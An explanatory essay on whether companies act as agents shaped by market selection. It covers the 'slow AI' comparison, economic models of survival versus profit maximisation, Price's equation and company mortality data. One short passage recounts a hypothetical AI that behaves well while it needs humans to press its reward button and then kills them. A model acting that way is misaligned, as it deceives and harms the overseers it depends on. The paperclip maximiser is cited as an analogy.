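# Companies as agents shaped by market selection, and whether they already steer people

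## The idea that companies behave like agents

A company, or business corporation, is a legal person that owns assets, operates through managers who answer to a board of directors, and belongs to its shareholders. Legal personality means that the company, rather than the people behind it, can hold property, sign contracts, bring lawsuits and face prosecution. Limited liability means that if the company fails, its shareholders lose only what they paid for their shares. A company can also outlive its founders. Several writers have concluded from these features that companies are already a kind of artificial agent, with aims that differ from those of the people inside them.

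Shareholders, directors and managers each hold part of the authority over a company. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger, but ordinarily cannot give managers orders. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Managers decide nearly everything else. Courts mostly stay out of these decisions. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors acted in the company's interest unless a challenger shows otherwise.

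The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, reviewed American case law and rejected the common belief that directors must maximise profit. Some rulings do support the belief. In Dodge v. Ford (1919), Michigan's highest court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and in 2010 a Delaware court told the directors of Craigslist much the same. But directors may spend money on employees, customers or the environment as long as they can defend the spending as good for shareholders in the long term. The law therefore gives directors considerable discretion, so if companies still pursue profit single-mindedly, something besides the law must explain it.

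The usual explanation for why companies behave like agents is selection. Selection happens when the members of a population differ, some last or spread more than others, and the survivors carry their traits forward, whether or not anyone intends the outcome. In market selection, companies grow, shrink or close depending on whether their conduct brings in money.

Optimisation is a broader idea, covering any search through possible arrangements that keeps moving towards a higher score on some measure. It can be deliberate, as when an engineer adjusts a wing for more lift, or undirected, as when natural selection shaped the wings of birds.

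An agent is a system whose goals and information best explain its actions. Agency is a matter of degree. A thermostat has very little, since it registers only the temperature and has one setting, and saying that it "wants" 20 degrees adds almost nothing to what the wiring diagram explains. A person has far more, including a model of the world, plans that run for years, and goals that he or she can weigh against each other and give up. Systems in between might be called proto-agents. They act as if they pursued goals but lack some of the other features, such as a unified model of the world or the ability to plan. Much of the argument about companies is over where they belong on this scale.

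### How the comparison developed

In December 2010 the British science fiction writer Charles Stross wrote a blog post about why voters feel powerless. He described companies as "hive organisms" and concluded that humanity was living "in the aftermath of an alien invasion". In his account, a company's members put growth, profitability and the avoidance of pain ahead of their own goals. By pain he meant lawsuits, prosecution and a falling share price. He wrote that people who cooperate can live very well, and that those who resist lose.

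Two objections appeared within days, from opposite directions. A writer at Futurismic (2010) set Stross's post beside a counterpoint from the economist Paul Krugman, who saw individual greed in the financial crisis rather than hive minds. At Lehman Brothers and AIG he saw "kleptocrats run wild", people who used the corporate form to enrich themselves and often ruined the company in the process. This is an extreme case of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone you hire to act in your interest rather than their own. It is a problem for Stross because a company looted by its own executives is doing little to pursue its own survival.

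Peter Frase (2010), in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*, liked the argument but thought it was really about capitalism. Marx had already described an endless cycle in which money buys commodities only to become more money, and had called the capitalist "capital personified". In Frase's reading, capital as a whole has the inhuman goal, and the company is just one place where that goal operates. So almost from the start there were three candidates for the agent: the executive, the company, and the economic system around them.

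In *The UFAI among us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Phil Goetz thought that companies had developed values very like ours, including loyalty, status, independence and power. (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI", an AI whose goals conflict with human ones.) He inferred that competition produces such values in any sufficiently intelligent system. He considered another explanation, that employees put their own values into the company, and tried to rule it out with an imaginary Apple employee called Joe. Goetz argued that if Joe were writing his wishes into Apple, the company would give its money to Joe and his favourite charity, whereas it actually makes money for itself.

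Readers quickly found a flaw in the argument. One cited executive pay as a case of insiders doing what Joe supposedly cannot. Another noted that "make money for Apple" means "make money for Apple's shareholders", who are people. Goetz admitted in the discussion that he had chosen the term UFAI "more for emotional impact than out of belief in its accuracy".

Kuipers made the most systematic case that companies behave like agents. He used the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which counts as an agent anything we can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. He wrote that a company's knowledge is partly in databases and memos but mostly in its employees' heads and skills, and that its reasoning happens through business processes, in which colleagues check one person's proposal against the company's goals before anyone acts on it. He also argued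 that a large company is distinct from even its most powerful member, because Apple could not have forced out its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985 if the two had been the same agent.

Both steps are weaker than Kuipers took them to be. A thermostat also meets the textbook definition of an agent, so a company can meet it without being much of an agent. The Jobs episode shows that Jobs was not Apple, but not that Apple was anything more than the people who outvoted him. Kuipers was careful elsewhere, denying that companies have consciousness, a conscience or even imagination, and he thought that responsible companies might well outlast selfish ones.

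Tim Maly added the idea of change over time in a short 2013 post on his blog Quiet Babylon, *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. He was responding to a scenario in which an AI earns a reward whenever humans press a button, behaves well for as long as it needs them, and kills them once it can press the button itself. He suggested that profit might work similarly. In his account, companies long made money by creating new products and improving customers' lives, so profit stayed close to human good without being the same thing, but companies then became powerful enough to make money in other ways. Maly offered no evidence of when this change happened, and said that his thoughts were hastily thrown together and came with about a million caveats.

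Stross (2018) called companies "very old, very slow AIs" in *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a keynote he gave in Leipzig in December 2017, and the phrase stuck. He dated the invention of companies to between 1553 and 1844. In 1844, Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act let people register a company for a fee. Before that, Stross said, founders had needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament.

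His model was the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would eventually turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips, regardless of the effect on the people who built it.

Stross argued that companies pursue revenue as a paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips. One company makes cars and another sells life insurance, but both need money, and a company that fails to get it goes bust or is absorbed by a bigger one. AI researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which very different final goals require the same intermediate ones. Yet Stross also listed several goals that companies pursue at once: the product, profit, expansion into new areas, and the wishes of whoever is currently in charge. He sometimes applied the comparison to groups of industries rather than single companies.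 In his account, the car industry alone is not a paperclip maximiser, but together with oil, road building and insurance it forms something like one, with about one and a quarter million road deaths a year as a side effect. The write-up at Boing Boing (2017), whose author claimed to share the "slow AI" view with Stross and Ted Chiang, left out much of this and described companies as optimising for one kind of growth above everything else.

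Chiang (2017), also a science fiction writer, used the comparison instead to explain why some technologists fear superintelligent AI. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, published in the same month as the Leipzig talk, he discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the Earth in strawberry fields. He wrote that such a machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea, and that companies lack it too. The people who run companies presumably have insight, but the market does not reward them for using it. Chiang concluded that these technologists have "created a devil in their own image".

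Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agreed that capitalism resembles the superintelligent AI people fear, but denied that the resemblance is evidence that such AI is imaginary. Evolution optimises for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability, so we should expect non-human optimisers to resemble each other. Fusion power plants would likewise resemble stars, and nobody thinks that makes them impossible. Some of his readers protested that Chiang was only criticising capitalism. But Chiang did write that the fears of AI, though probably sincere, need not reflect a real threat, and Alexander's reply succeeds against that claim.

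### Four separate claims

The idea that companies are artificial agents bundles together at least four claims:

1. Markets select among companies, so that conduct which brings in money spreads and conduct which does not dies out.
2. The result behaves like an agent, with goals that are not simply those of its managers or owners.
3. Companies steer people against their interests. They change what people do in ways that serve the company, by means that they adjust according to how well those means work, and they leave people worse off by their own informed judgement.
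4. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are therefore less in control of their systems than they appear.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. A river sorts pebbles by size without being an agent. Similarly, the economist Armen Alchian's theory that competition can pick out profitable companies even when their managers guess blindly supports the claim about selection, but not the claim that companies reason. Kuipers's argument from business processes does not depend on selection, since it would apply just as well to a monopoly that no competitor could threaten. Harm does not require a corporate agent either, since Krugman's kleptocrats can do plenty of it using the company as their tool. And a company could be an agent in the full sense and still make its money by selling people things they are glad to have bought.

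The claim about AI developers needs the most additional support. It requires showing that market pressure affects the decisions that shape a model, and that nobody inside the company can resist that pressure. The closest support in the older texts is Kuipers's remark that checks and balances inside a company prevent even a founder, chief executive or board member from substantially changing its priorities. This is too strong as a general rule, because a founder who holds most of the votes can replace the board, and Kuipers himself placed companies on a spectrum, with the smallest ones indistinguishable from their creators.

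### What people conclude from the comparison

People who accept the comparison draw three quite different conclusions from it. Stross and Chiang concluded that companies are already dangerous and that the public worries about the wrong machines.

Others argue that if companies are misaligned agents, meaning agents whose goals differ from ours, then we can evidently live with misaligned agents. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls companies sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good, and it expects intelligent machines to turn out far less nightmarish than people fear. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* bases its reassurance on the idea that organisations already have preferences and a lot of power to optimise for them. It also records the natural objection, from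 the AI-risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser, that organisations should not count because they are less versatile than human beings.

Katja Grace set out this reasoning more carefully in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* in August 2022. She took the standard argument that advanced AI threatens human survival and replaced "AI system" with "corporation". The resulting argument is that companies pursue goals that diverge from human ones and can do things far beyond any individual, so the future should be very bad. Few people believe that about companies, so the argument either proves too much or leaves something out. Grace suggested that companies might be safer because they consist of humans who can rein them in, or because they are not smart enough or not coherent enough. If one of these keeps us safe from companies, the argument about AI needs to include it, along with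 reasons to think AI is different.

Grace was asking for a better argument, not concluding that AI is harmless, and still called existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. A better argument looks possible, because a company that runs on people cannot react faster than they do and needs their cooperation, while software has neither limit. Companies are also an easy test case. The most powerful human organisations are states, and their nuclear arsenals make them less reassuring than companies.

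The remaining conclusion is that centuries of experience with boards, liability and regulators might teach us how to control AI. Stross described regulatory agencies as the existing defence against paperclip maximisers and credited regulation with making cars far safer. He also described two ways in which regulators fail. They can be captured, when they come from the industry they oversee and go on serving it, and they can lag behind technology. The European Union's rule on cookie notices arrived in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track their visitors. Kuipers noted that shame and guilt do much to keep people decent, whereas a company that feels neither can treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

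One complaint about the whole comparison is that it singles out companies. A commenter on *The UFAI among us* found it amusing that people "of a certain political bent" call companies superintelligences but never say the same of governments and religions. The commenter was apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped originate the worry about AI, since a reply attributes the view to "Eliezer". Someone answered that only companies have legal personality, which is wrong because governments and churches can also own property, make contracts and go to court. Kuipers in effect conceded the complaint before anyone raised it with him, by grouping companies, unions, governments and churches in the same category.

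A better reason to treat companies separately is that a company has to close or sell itself if it keeps spending more than it can earn, borrow or raise from investors, whereas a state can tax and a church can live on gifts. Whether this sets companies apart in practice depends on what behavior the financial pressure rewards and how strong it is.

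## What market competition selects for

Market competition selects for profit to some extent, because a company that keeps losing money eventually runs out of it. But surviving is different from maximising profit, and under some conditions a company has to choose between them. The companies still trading after many decades are therefore not necessarily those that made as much as they could. Economists have worked on this question since 1950.

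### Alchian's argument

Armen Alchian was one of the first economists to work at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces his argument to what he saw there. Aircraft makers predicted their costs from learning curves, which describe how the labour needed for each plane falls as a factory builds more. Alchian found that these predictions were wrong by an average of 25 per cent over a run of 1,000 planes. With errors that large, nobody could reliably choose between two programmes of similar cost.

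Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) applied the same idea to business in general. When the future is uncertain, each action a manager might take has a range of possible results, and the ranges for different actions overlap. Suppose one product would earn 10 on average but could lose 20, while another would earn 8 on average and never less than 6. Alchian thought it made no sense to ask which of these is the maximum. A manager can prefer one range to the other, but the preference depends on how much risk the manager will accept, which the goal of maximising profit does not specify. Alchian thought that maximising average profit instead dodged the problem, because the average ignores how widely the results are spread.

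Alchian asked which companies survive, rather than what their managers decide. Companies that make a profit stay in business and those that lose money go out of business, whatever their managers were trying to do. This standard is lower than maximum profit, because a company only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compared it to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if every runner loafs.

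He also imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An onlooker might credit them with foresight, though they had none. If the petrol supply then moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver has changed course.

Companies can also survive for a long time by luck. Alchian borrowed a thought experiment from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players' heirs continued the game, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A company's survival for a hundred years is therefore weak evidence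 of skill unless one knows how many companies started alongside it and what risks they took.

Alchian believed that managers imitate and experiment rather than act at random. They copy whatever successful companies seem to have in common, such as a conventional mark-up or a customary advertising policy. Their experiments need not lead to the best policy, because conditions change between trials and a company that accepts only improvements can get stuck, like a short-sighted grasshopper that has climbed to the top of one rock in a heap. Some companies innovate by accident, when they copy a rival badly and the mistake is profitable. Alchian offered imitation, innovation and positive profit as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

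The argument can be used to predict how a population of companies will change, but not what any one company will do. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says in a survey that it has not changed its workforce. Companies that already happened to use less labour per machine now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive. The average company becomes less labour-intensive even if no company adjusted.

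HET Website's *The Maximization Debates* recounts an objection from the economist Edith Penrose, who asked what creates competition in the first place, if not people seeking profit. Alchian replied that she had confused intended profit with realised profit, and that only realised profit decides who stays in business. He was right about survival, but Penrose's question still matters for explaining where competitors come from. Few people start a company without hoping to make money from it, and without new competitors, a company that makes little effort can continue that way.

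### Friedman's "as if" and Koopmans's objection

In 1953 Milton Friedman drew a much stronger conclusion, that companies behave as if they were rationally maximising their expected returns and had all the information they needed to do so. Managers do not solve the economist's equations, just as expert billiard players do not solve equations of motion. But a player whose shots did not come out roughly as the equations prescribe would not be an expert, and a company whose decisions were far from maximising returns would lose resources and could survive only with money from outside. Friedman argued that economists could therefore assume maximisation without asking managers how they decide.

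Selection alone does not justify Friedman's move from "better than the competition" to "as good as possible". It can only work on what companies have tried, so the most profitable policy cannot spread if no company in the industry has found it. The economists Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that Alchian knew this well. His colleague Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that intense competition would leave only companies that had come close to the best policy by luck or skill. Levallois reads Alchian as sharing Enke's confidence, but Alchian's conclusion suggests otherwise. He warned that an economist who expects companies to converge on the best possible action "may be pushing his luck too far".

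Tjalling Koopmans objected on different grounds in 1957. If economists believe in profit maximisation because some process punishes departures from it, he wrote, then "we should postulate that basis itself". They should model what firms earn and which ones grow or close, then see what follows. Economists who later took his advice often reached different conclusions from those Friedman expected.

### What persists

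Any model of market selection needs traits that last long enough for selection to act on them. If a company sets its prices well this year and at random next year, its growth does nothing to spread good pricing. Critics complained that Alchian had never said what plays the part of genes. He told Penrose that he had added the biological analogy only to help readers and that the theory stood without it. That is a fair defence if the theory only has to explain which companies survive one bad year, but a practice can spread gradually only with some form of heredity, meaning that companies keep their practices or pass them on to others.

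In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that market competition selects among companies' routines. A routine is a settled way of doing things inside a company, from how one clerk handles an invoice to how a whole factory runs. Nelson and Winter modeled routines on individual skills. A good typist types "through" without thinking but has to slow down for "hguorht". The steps of a skill follow one another automatically, and skilled people often cannot explain how they do it.

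Nelson and Winter argue that companies remember how to do things by doing them. In a car factory, a half-built car arriving at a worker's station both makes the next job possible and signals that it is time to do it. Finishing that job sets off the next one down the line. No manual contains everything the factory can do. The knowledge is spread across workers who each know their own part and share a local dialect, in which newcomers have to learn what words like "promptly" and "too hot" mean. This knowledge lasts as long as they keep working. The company has no reason to retain skills that the work doesn't use, such as a lathe operator's ability to cook.

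Nelson and Winter also saw a routine as a truce among people whose interests differ. Managers try to repeat a good routine at a new site, and rivals try to imitate it, but neither is easy because much of the knowledge is unspoken.

The idea that selection acts on companies' routines fits some companies better than others. Nelson and Winter had in mind companies that supply much the same goods for long periods, and they thought it fitted research laboratories and consulting firms poorly. They also suggested that a company with many scattered sites may keep most of its memory in the individual plants. A plant might then pass from one corporation to another with its routines intact, and selection would preserve a way of running a plant, whoever owned it. How faithfully companies carry their routines forward has to be measured, and the Price equation, from biology, separates this from the effect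 of selection.

### How maximising profit can lead to bankruptcy

Even if routines persisted perfectly, selection might not favour the ones that maximise profit, because bankruptcy depends partly on chance.

Take a company that gains one unit of money each period with probability 0.55 and loses one with probability 0.45. This is a good business, earning 0.1 units a period on average. It goes bankrupt if its capital ever reaches zero. Assume to begin with that it keeps everything it earns, and let r be the chance that its capital ever falls one unit below its present level. Either the company loses at once, or it gains and must then fall by two units, one after the other, which has probability r². So

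r = 0.45 + 0.55r²

The solutions are 1 and 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The smaller one applies because the company gains on average. A company that starts with k units of capital has to fall by one unit k times to go bankrupt, so its chance of ever going bankrupt is (0.45/0.55)^k. That is about 37 per cent for k = 5 and 2 per cent for k = 20. Most of the risk comes early, because a company that survives its first years has usually built up reserves.

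If the same company starts with 5 units and pays out everything above that reserve, its capital never exceeds 5, so five losses in a row are always enough to bankrupt it. The chance of five straight losses is nearly 2 per cent in any five periods, and it never shrinks because the reserve never grows. Bankruptcy is therefore certain, after 45 periods on average. A reserve of 20 raises the average to about 2,800 periods, but bankruptcy is still certain.

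The owners have a good reason to choose the policy that ends in bankruptcy, because money that never leaves the company is worth nothing to them and they prefer dividends sooner. If they value money 1 per cent less for each period they wait, their best reserve is 7 units, and a company that starts with this reserve lasts about 99 periods on average. If it kept all its money instead, it would have a 75 per cent chance of lasting for ever, but its owners would receive nothing.

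Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, an entrepreneur raises capital from investors, and the company's earnings then fluctuate at random around an average. The entrepreneur decides when to pay dividends and, within limits, how much risk to take. The company fails when its capital reaches zero. Profit is the expected total of all dividends, with later ones discounted at the market rate of interest. They defined profit by dividends rather than earnings because a company that maximised its discounted earnings would never pay anything out, in order to delay bankruptcy as long as possible.

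They showed that the most profitable policy is to pay the owners nothing until capital reaches a certain level, called the barrier, and then to pay out everything above it. Below the barrier, a dollar kept in the company adds more than a dollar to the value of future dividends, partly by making failure less likely. Each further dollar adds less, until at the barrier keeping a dollar and paying it out are worth the same. Capital therefore never rises past the barrier, and each time it gets there, there is some chance that a run of losses will take it to zero before it returns. The company faces that chance over and over, so it is certain to fail eventually, and the expected time until it fails is finite.

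Other policies can avoid this. If the company pays out at a constant rate w that is lower than its average earnings m, and the variance of its earnings is s, its chance of surviving for ever from a starting capital of y is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

The company in the example has m = 0.1 and s = 0.99. If it starts with 20 units and pays out half of its average earnings, this formula gives it roughly an 87 per cent chance of lasting for ever. So a company can pay its investors regularly and still have a good chance of surviving.

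Investors will back such a company, even when they could back a profit maximiser, as long as it offers the going rate of return. When companies differ in how productive they can be, the better ones can offer that rate and still have money left over, which an entrepreneur can use to build a cushion. New companies also keep entering the market. If each new generation includes some with a chance of lasting for ever, these accumulate, while profit maximisers fail about as fast as new ones arrive. Dutta and Radner concluded that, after a long time, practically all the surviving companies will be ones that did not maximise profit.

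The figure of 2,800 periods suggests that "a long time" may be very long. The result also counts companies regardless of size. Dutta and Radner mention a related model in which survival-minded companies make up most of the population while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. They left out takeovers, and admitted that the threat of one might stop managers from piling up too much cash. They argued that letting failing companies raise fresh money would only delay the outcome, provided that each rescue cost more than the one before. The result fails if competitors can copy the most productive company instantly and without limit, because investors would then have no reason to accept less than maximum profit.

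### When profit maximisers win

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, studied markets without chance. In their basic model, companies can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, and everyone foresees prices correctly. Friedman is partly right in this model. Among companies with equally patient owners, one that keeps earning a lower return than a profit-maximising rival eventually becomes negligibly small relative to that rival.

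The condition about patience matters because a company's growth depends on how much its owners reinvest as well as on how much it earns. Suppose one company turns 100 into 110 each year and its owners reinvest 90 per cent of that, leaving it with 99. A less profitable company turns 100 into 106, but its owners reinvest 95 per cent, leaving it with 100.7. The less profitable company gains on the other every year and eventually displaces it.

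Even if all owners are equally patient, the market may not settle where economists would expect a market of profit maximisers to settle, because prices change as companies grow. Koopmans was right to worry about this. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, one company makes mostly good X and another mostly good Y, and customers want the two together, like left and right shoes. When the first company grows too large, there is a glut of X, the price of X collapses and the company loses much of its capital. Then there is a glut of Y. If customers need the goods in close enough proportion, these swings never die out, and customers never get the mix that would suit them best.

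The outcome is worse when two more companies join, each making some of both goods. Both new companies are wasteful, because the two specialists, suitably combined, could produce more of X and of Y from the same materials. Yet when the goods are complementary enough, the specialists disappear and only the wasteful companies remain, probably because a company that makes both goods suffers less from the price swings. In simulations, a newcomer using one specialist's better technology lost its money even when it started with a third of all the capital. The specialists could have won by merging, since a single owner would have divided the capital between them sensibly.

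Outside investors could in principle prevent this by moving money to whichever company is about to do well. If they all forecast correctly, they never fund an inefficient company, so competition has none to eliminate. But companies favoured by investors who forecast badly can stay open for as long as those investors have money. The exception Friedman had mentioned for outside money is therefore a large one.

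In an example from Blume and Easley, one investor relies on forecasts that would be correct if everybody shared them, while another puts 87.5 per cent of their wealth into one technology and the rest into a plainly inferior one. The first investor ends up with all the wealth only by starting with more than about 99.94 per cent of it. But when investors are equally patient and can trade claims on every possible future event, those with accurate beliefs win, as Blume and Easley explain in their 2007 survey. When they can't trade all such claims, optimists can push asset prices so high that better-informed investors spend their money instead of saving it, and their share of the wealth shrinks.

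### Persistence, growth and profit

In these models, selection favours traders who avoid losing everything and whose wealth grows steadily, which is different from earning the highest expected profit. An investment that multiplies money by 1.6 or by 0.5 with equal probability gains 5 per cent on average. But someone who keeps reinvesting everything will typically have one bad period for every good one, and 1.6 × 0.5 is 0.8, so they lose a fifth of their money every two periods. Blume and Easley's survey describes the opposite approach, known in betting as the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected growth rate of wealth. A trader whose share of the market's wealth has the fastest expected growth eventually owns all of it.

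This weakens the common view that companies only maximise profit, along with Stross's comparison of companies to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. A company has to bring in money, but how much it needs depends on its rivals and investors, and its managers have some choice over how to use anything beyond that. They can put it into a cash reserve, a new factory, better wages or a grander head office, and managers who enjoy running a large company may prefer any of these to paying a dividend. Shareholders may well get less from a company that is built to last than from one that pays them generously and then fails.

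Survival is also weak evidence that a company serves its customers well. Alchian's test counts only the money that comes in, so a company can pass it by making a better product than its rivals or by having no rivals. In Blume and Easley's basic model, the only producer of a good cannot disappear, however badly its owner runs it, because the good's price would rise without limit as the company shrank.

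## How strong selection among companies is

Selection among companies is weak by the standards of biology. Companies differ greatly in productivity, but the more productive ones grow only slightly faster and often lose their advantage. In the manufacturing industries economists have studied most closely, most improvement comes from companies changing how they work, with a smaller part coming from good companies displacing bad ones.

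### Yudkowsky's objection

Competition alone does not make companies evolve, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He was replying to the technologist Perry Metzger, who had written that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how strong that pressure is.

Companies compete, sometimes spin off new companies and sometimes die. But a spin-off may not be much like its parent, because much of a company's character comes from its top managers, who can't be copied into the new company. If a company no longer resembles its ancestor four generations back, the effects of selection on that ancestor have been lost. The effects of selection then can't accumulate over more than about four generations, however long selection continues.

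Cells copy genes far more accurately than companies copy themselves, with about one error per hundred million DNA letters in each generation. A gene that gives its carriers a 3 per cent advantage can therefore stay intact over the 768 generations it takes to spread through a population. A second gene that depends on it can then start to spread, and complex organs build up through many such steps. Yudkowsky estimated that even if companies copied themselves perfectly, they had been through ten generations at most.

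He gave a list of conditions which, if they all hold, let selection build complex adaptations:

- The entities replicate.
- They differ substantially in their characteristics.
- They differ substantially in how much they reproduce.
- The same characteristics keep going together with more reproduction.
- Offspring inherit those characteristics accurately over many generations.
- New entities often replace a large part of the population.
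- All of this stays true through many rounds.

Stars fail most of these conditions, although some selection acts on them. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be in tonight's sky, so the stars we see are longer-lived than the average star that ever formed. But stars do not pass their longevity on to later stars, and nobody expects astronomers to find intricate machinery inside them that keeps them burning. Yudkowsky thought bankruptcy acts on companies much as this selection acts on stars, removing incompetent ones so that those we observe are more competent than average, but that it does not build up complex adaptations.

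He concluded that the complexity of companies comes mainly from human design, based on how much information design and selection each supply. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so a design that takes a thousand bits to specify is one out of 2 to the power of 1,000. In biology, mutations are random, so selection has to supply all of those bits. In business, people think up the whole design, and selection by bankruptcy supplies only "a handful of additional bits".

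That figure can be checked against the rate at which companies fail, because that rate limits how strongly failure can select among them. If half of all companies fail, any particular feature can be at most twice as common among the survivors as it was before, and a doubling is one bit of selection.

### Price's equation

The standard way to measure selection is an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970. Yudkowsky used its simplest form, which assumes perfect inheritance. Companies need the full form:

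change in average z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × d)/W

Here z is a characteristic, such as 1 for a company that uses some practice and 0 for a company that does not. The company's growth factor over one period is w, the average growth factor is W, and the change in the company's z during the period is d. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when companies with a high z tend to grow faster, and E is an average. Both give large companies more weight than small ones. The first term is the effect of selection. The second, the transmission term, covers everything that happens inside companies, including forgetting, learning and copying.

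Suppose companies using a certain practice make up half of an industry. They grow by a factor of 1.10 each period, and the others stay the same size. The average growth factor is 1.05, and the covariance between using the practice and growth is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.025. Dividing by 1.05 gives about 0.024, so selection raises the practice's share of the industry from 50 to about 52.4 per cent in one period.

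Suppose that 5 per cent of the users drop the practice each period. The transmission term is 0.5 × 1.10 × (−0.05)/1.05, or about −2.6 percentage points. This more than cancels the gain, so the practice's share falls slightly. If users keep dropping it at this rate, its share eventually settles at 45 per cent. If 10 per cent drop it each period, it eventually disappears from the industry, even though the companies using it always grow faster than the rest.

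Under Price's equation, selection favours a trait only if companies with it grow faster than companies without it. Yudkowsky gave the example of a "Frodo gene" that saves its whole species from extinction but becomes no more common, because those without the gene benefit equally. Likewise, a company whose lobbying saves its entire industry gains no advantage over its competitors. And if the law makes every company in an industry follow the same practice, selection cannot change how common it is, however much it affects profits.

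### How often companies fail

The best-known figures on how long companies last come from *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), which followed 26,561 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped. About half the companies in any cohort died within ten years. Estimates of the time it took for half to die ranged from 7 to 12 years, and the lowest came from a method that left out companies still alive in 2009. A company's chance of dying in a given year was roughly the same whatever its age.

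Mergers and acquisitions made up 45.1 per cent of these deaths, while bankruptcies made up only 4.5 per cent and liquidations 3.5 per cent. If companies had died only through bankruptcy and liquidation, at the same rates, their half-life would have been about 125 years. That is probably too long, because another 43 per cent of the deaths were recorded as "unlisted" or "other", which may well include failures. Counting all of those as failures brings the half-life down to about 20 years. On these figures, failure provides at most one bit of selection every 20 years, or five bits in a century, so Yudkowsky's "handful" was about right.

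Mergers are harder to interpret because, as Daepp and colleagues point out, a company often survives in some form inside its buyer. Its routines may carry on there, spread to the rest of the buyer's business or vanish within a year, and sales reports don't show which of these happened.

A death rate that does not depend on age is further evidence against strong selection. If some companies were consistently much better than others, the weak ones would die first, and the survivors of each cohort would become less likely to die as they aged. Strong selection could still be hidden if companies also grow rigid with age and this raises their death rate enough to cancel the effect. Strong selection could also happen before companies go public, since a company has to do fairly well to reach that point.

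There is some evidence that companies are weeded out early. In *On the Mortality of Companies*, Richmond and Roehner (2022) found that the death rate of American start-ups falls for roughly the first 20 years, using data with more than 500,000 companies in each yearly cohort. The survivors may not have been better to begin with, since chance alone can make most failures come early, as in the bankruptcy example above.

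Richmond and Roehner also reported that company death rates rise again in old age, but on much thinner evidence. They used 53 companies that were in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London stock market, when it began in 1984 and were missing from it in 2021. Leaving out the companies that were still in the index makes old companies seem more likely to die than they are.

A constant death rate cannot be right for every company either. Daepp and colleagues calculated that if 100 million companies each had about a 10 per cent chance of dying every year, about 4,500 would reach 100 years old and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries, and the Japanese company Kongo Gumi, reputedly founded in 578, survived until 2006. A small minority must face a much lower risk of dying than the rest, as they do in Dutta and Radner's model.

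### Whether better companies grow faster

Selection also works through growth, since a company that doubles in size spreads its practices as much as one that founds an identical company. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, measured this for 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, the UK and the US, mostly between 2000 and 2007. They divided each industry's productivity growth into the part that comes from more productive companies employing a larger share of the industry's workers and the part that comes from companies becoming more productive themselves. These two parts closely match the two terms of Price's equation.

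The first part was small. In the median industry it made up 10 per cent of productivity growth in France, 9 per cent in the US and 6 per cent in the UK. In Germany it was −1 per cent, meaning that employment moved slightly towards less productive companies. Selection was no stronger in the US and UK, despite their reputation for freer markets, and it was not reliably strong in any one industry. In textiles, for example, the figure was 57 per cent in France and negative in the other three countries.

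Dosi and colleagues also tested whether productive companies increase their sales faster. Productivity explained between 14 and 19 per cent of the variation in sales growth, depending on the country. But nearly all of this came from recent changes in productivity, and lasting differences between companies explained almost nothing. In a typical industry, a company that became 10 per cent more productive grew about 2 percentage points faster that year. If it stayed at the new level, its growth got no further boost. Even the first effect may be overstated, because a jump in sales raises output per worker until the company hires more people.

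This is a serious problem for the idea that markets reliably select the best companies, because selection can only accumulate if lasting differences between companies affect their growth. Very large productivity differences evidently persist. In the average British industry, a company one standard deviation above the mean in productivity produced more than three times as much per worker as one a standard deviation below it.

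However, the data did not show when companies had opened or closed, and Dosi and colleagues left out companies with fewer than 20 employees. They found stronger selection among small and medium-sized companies than among large ones, so selection may be strongest among the companies they left out.

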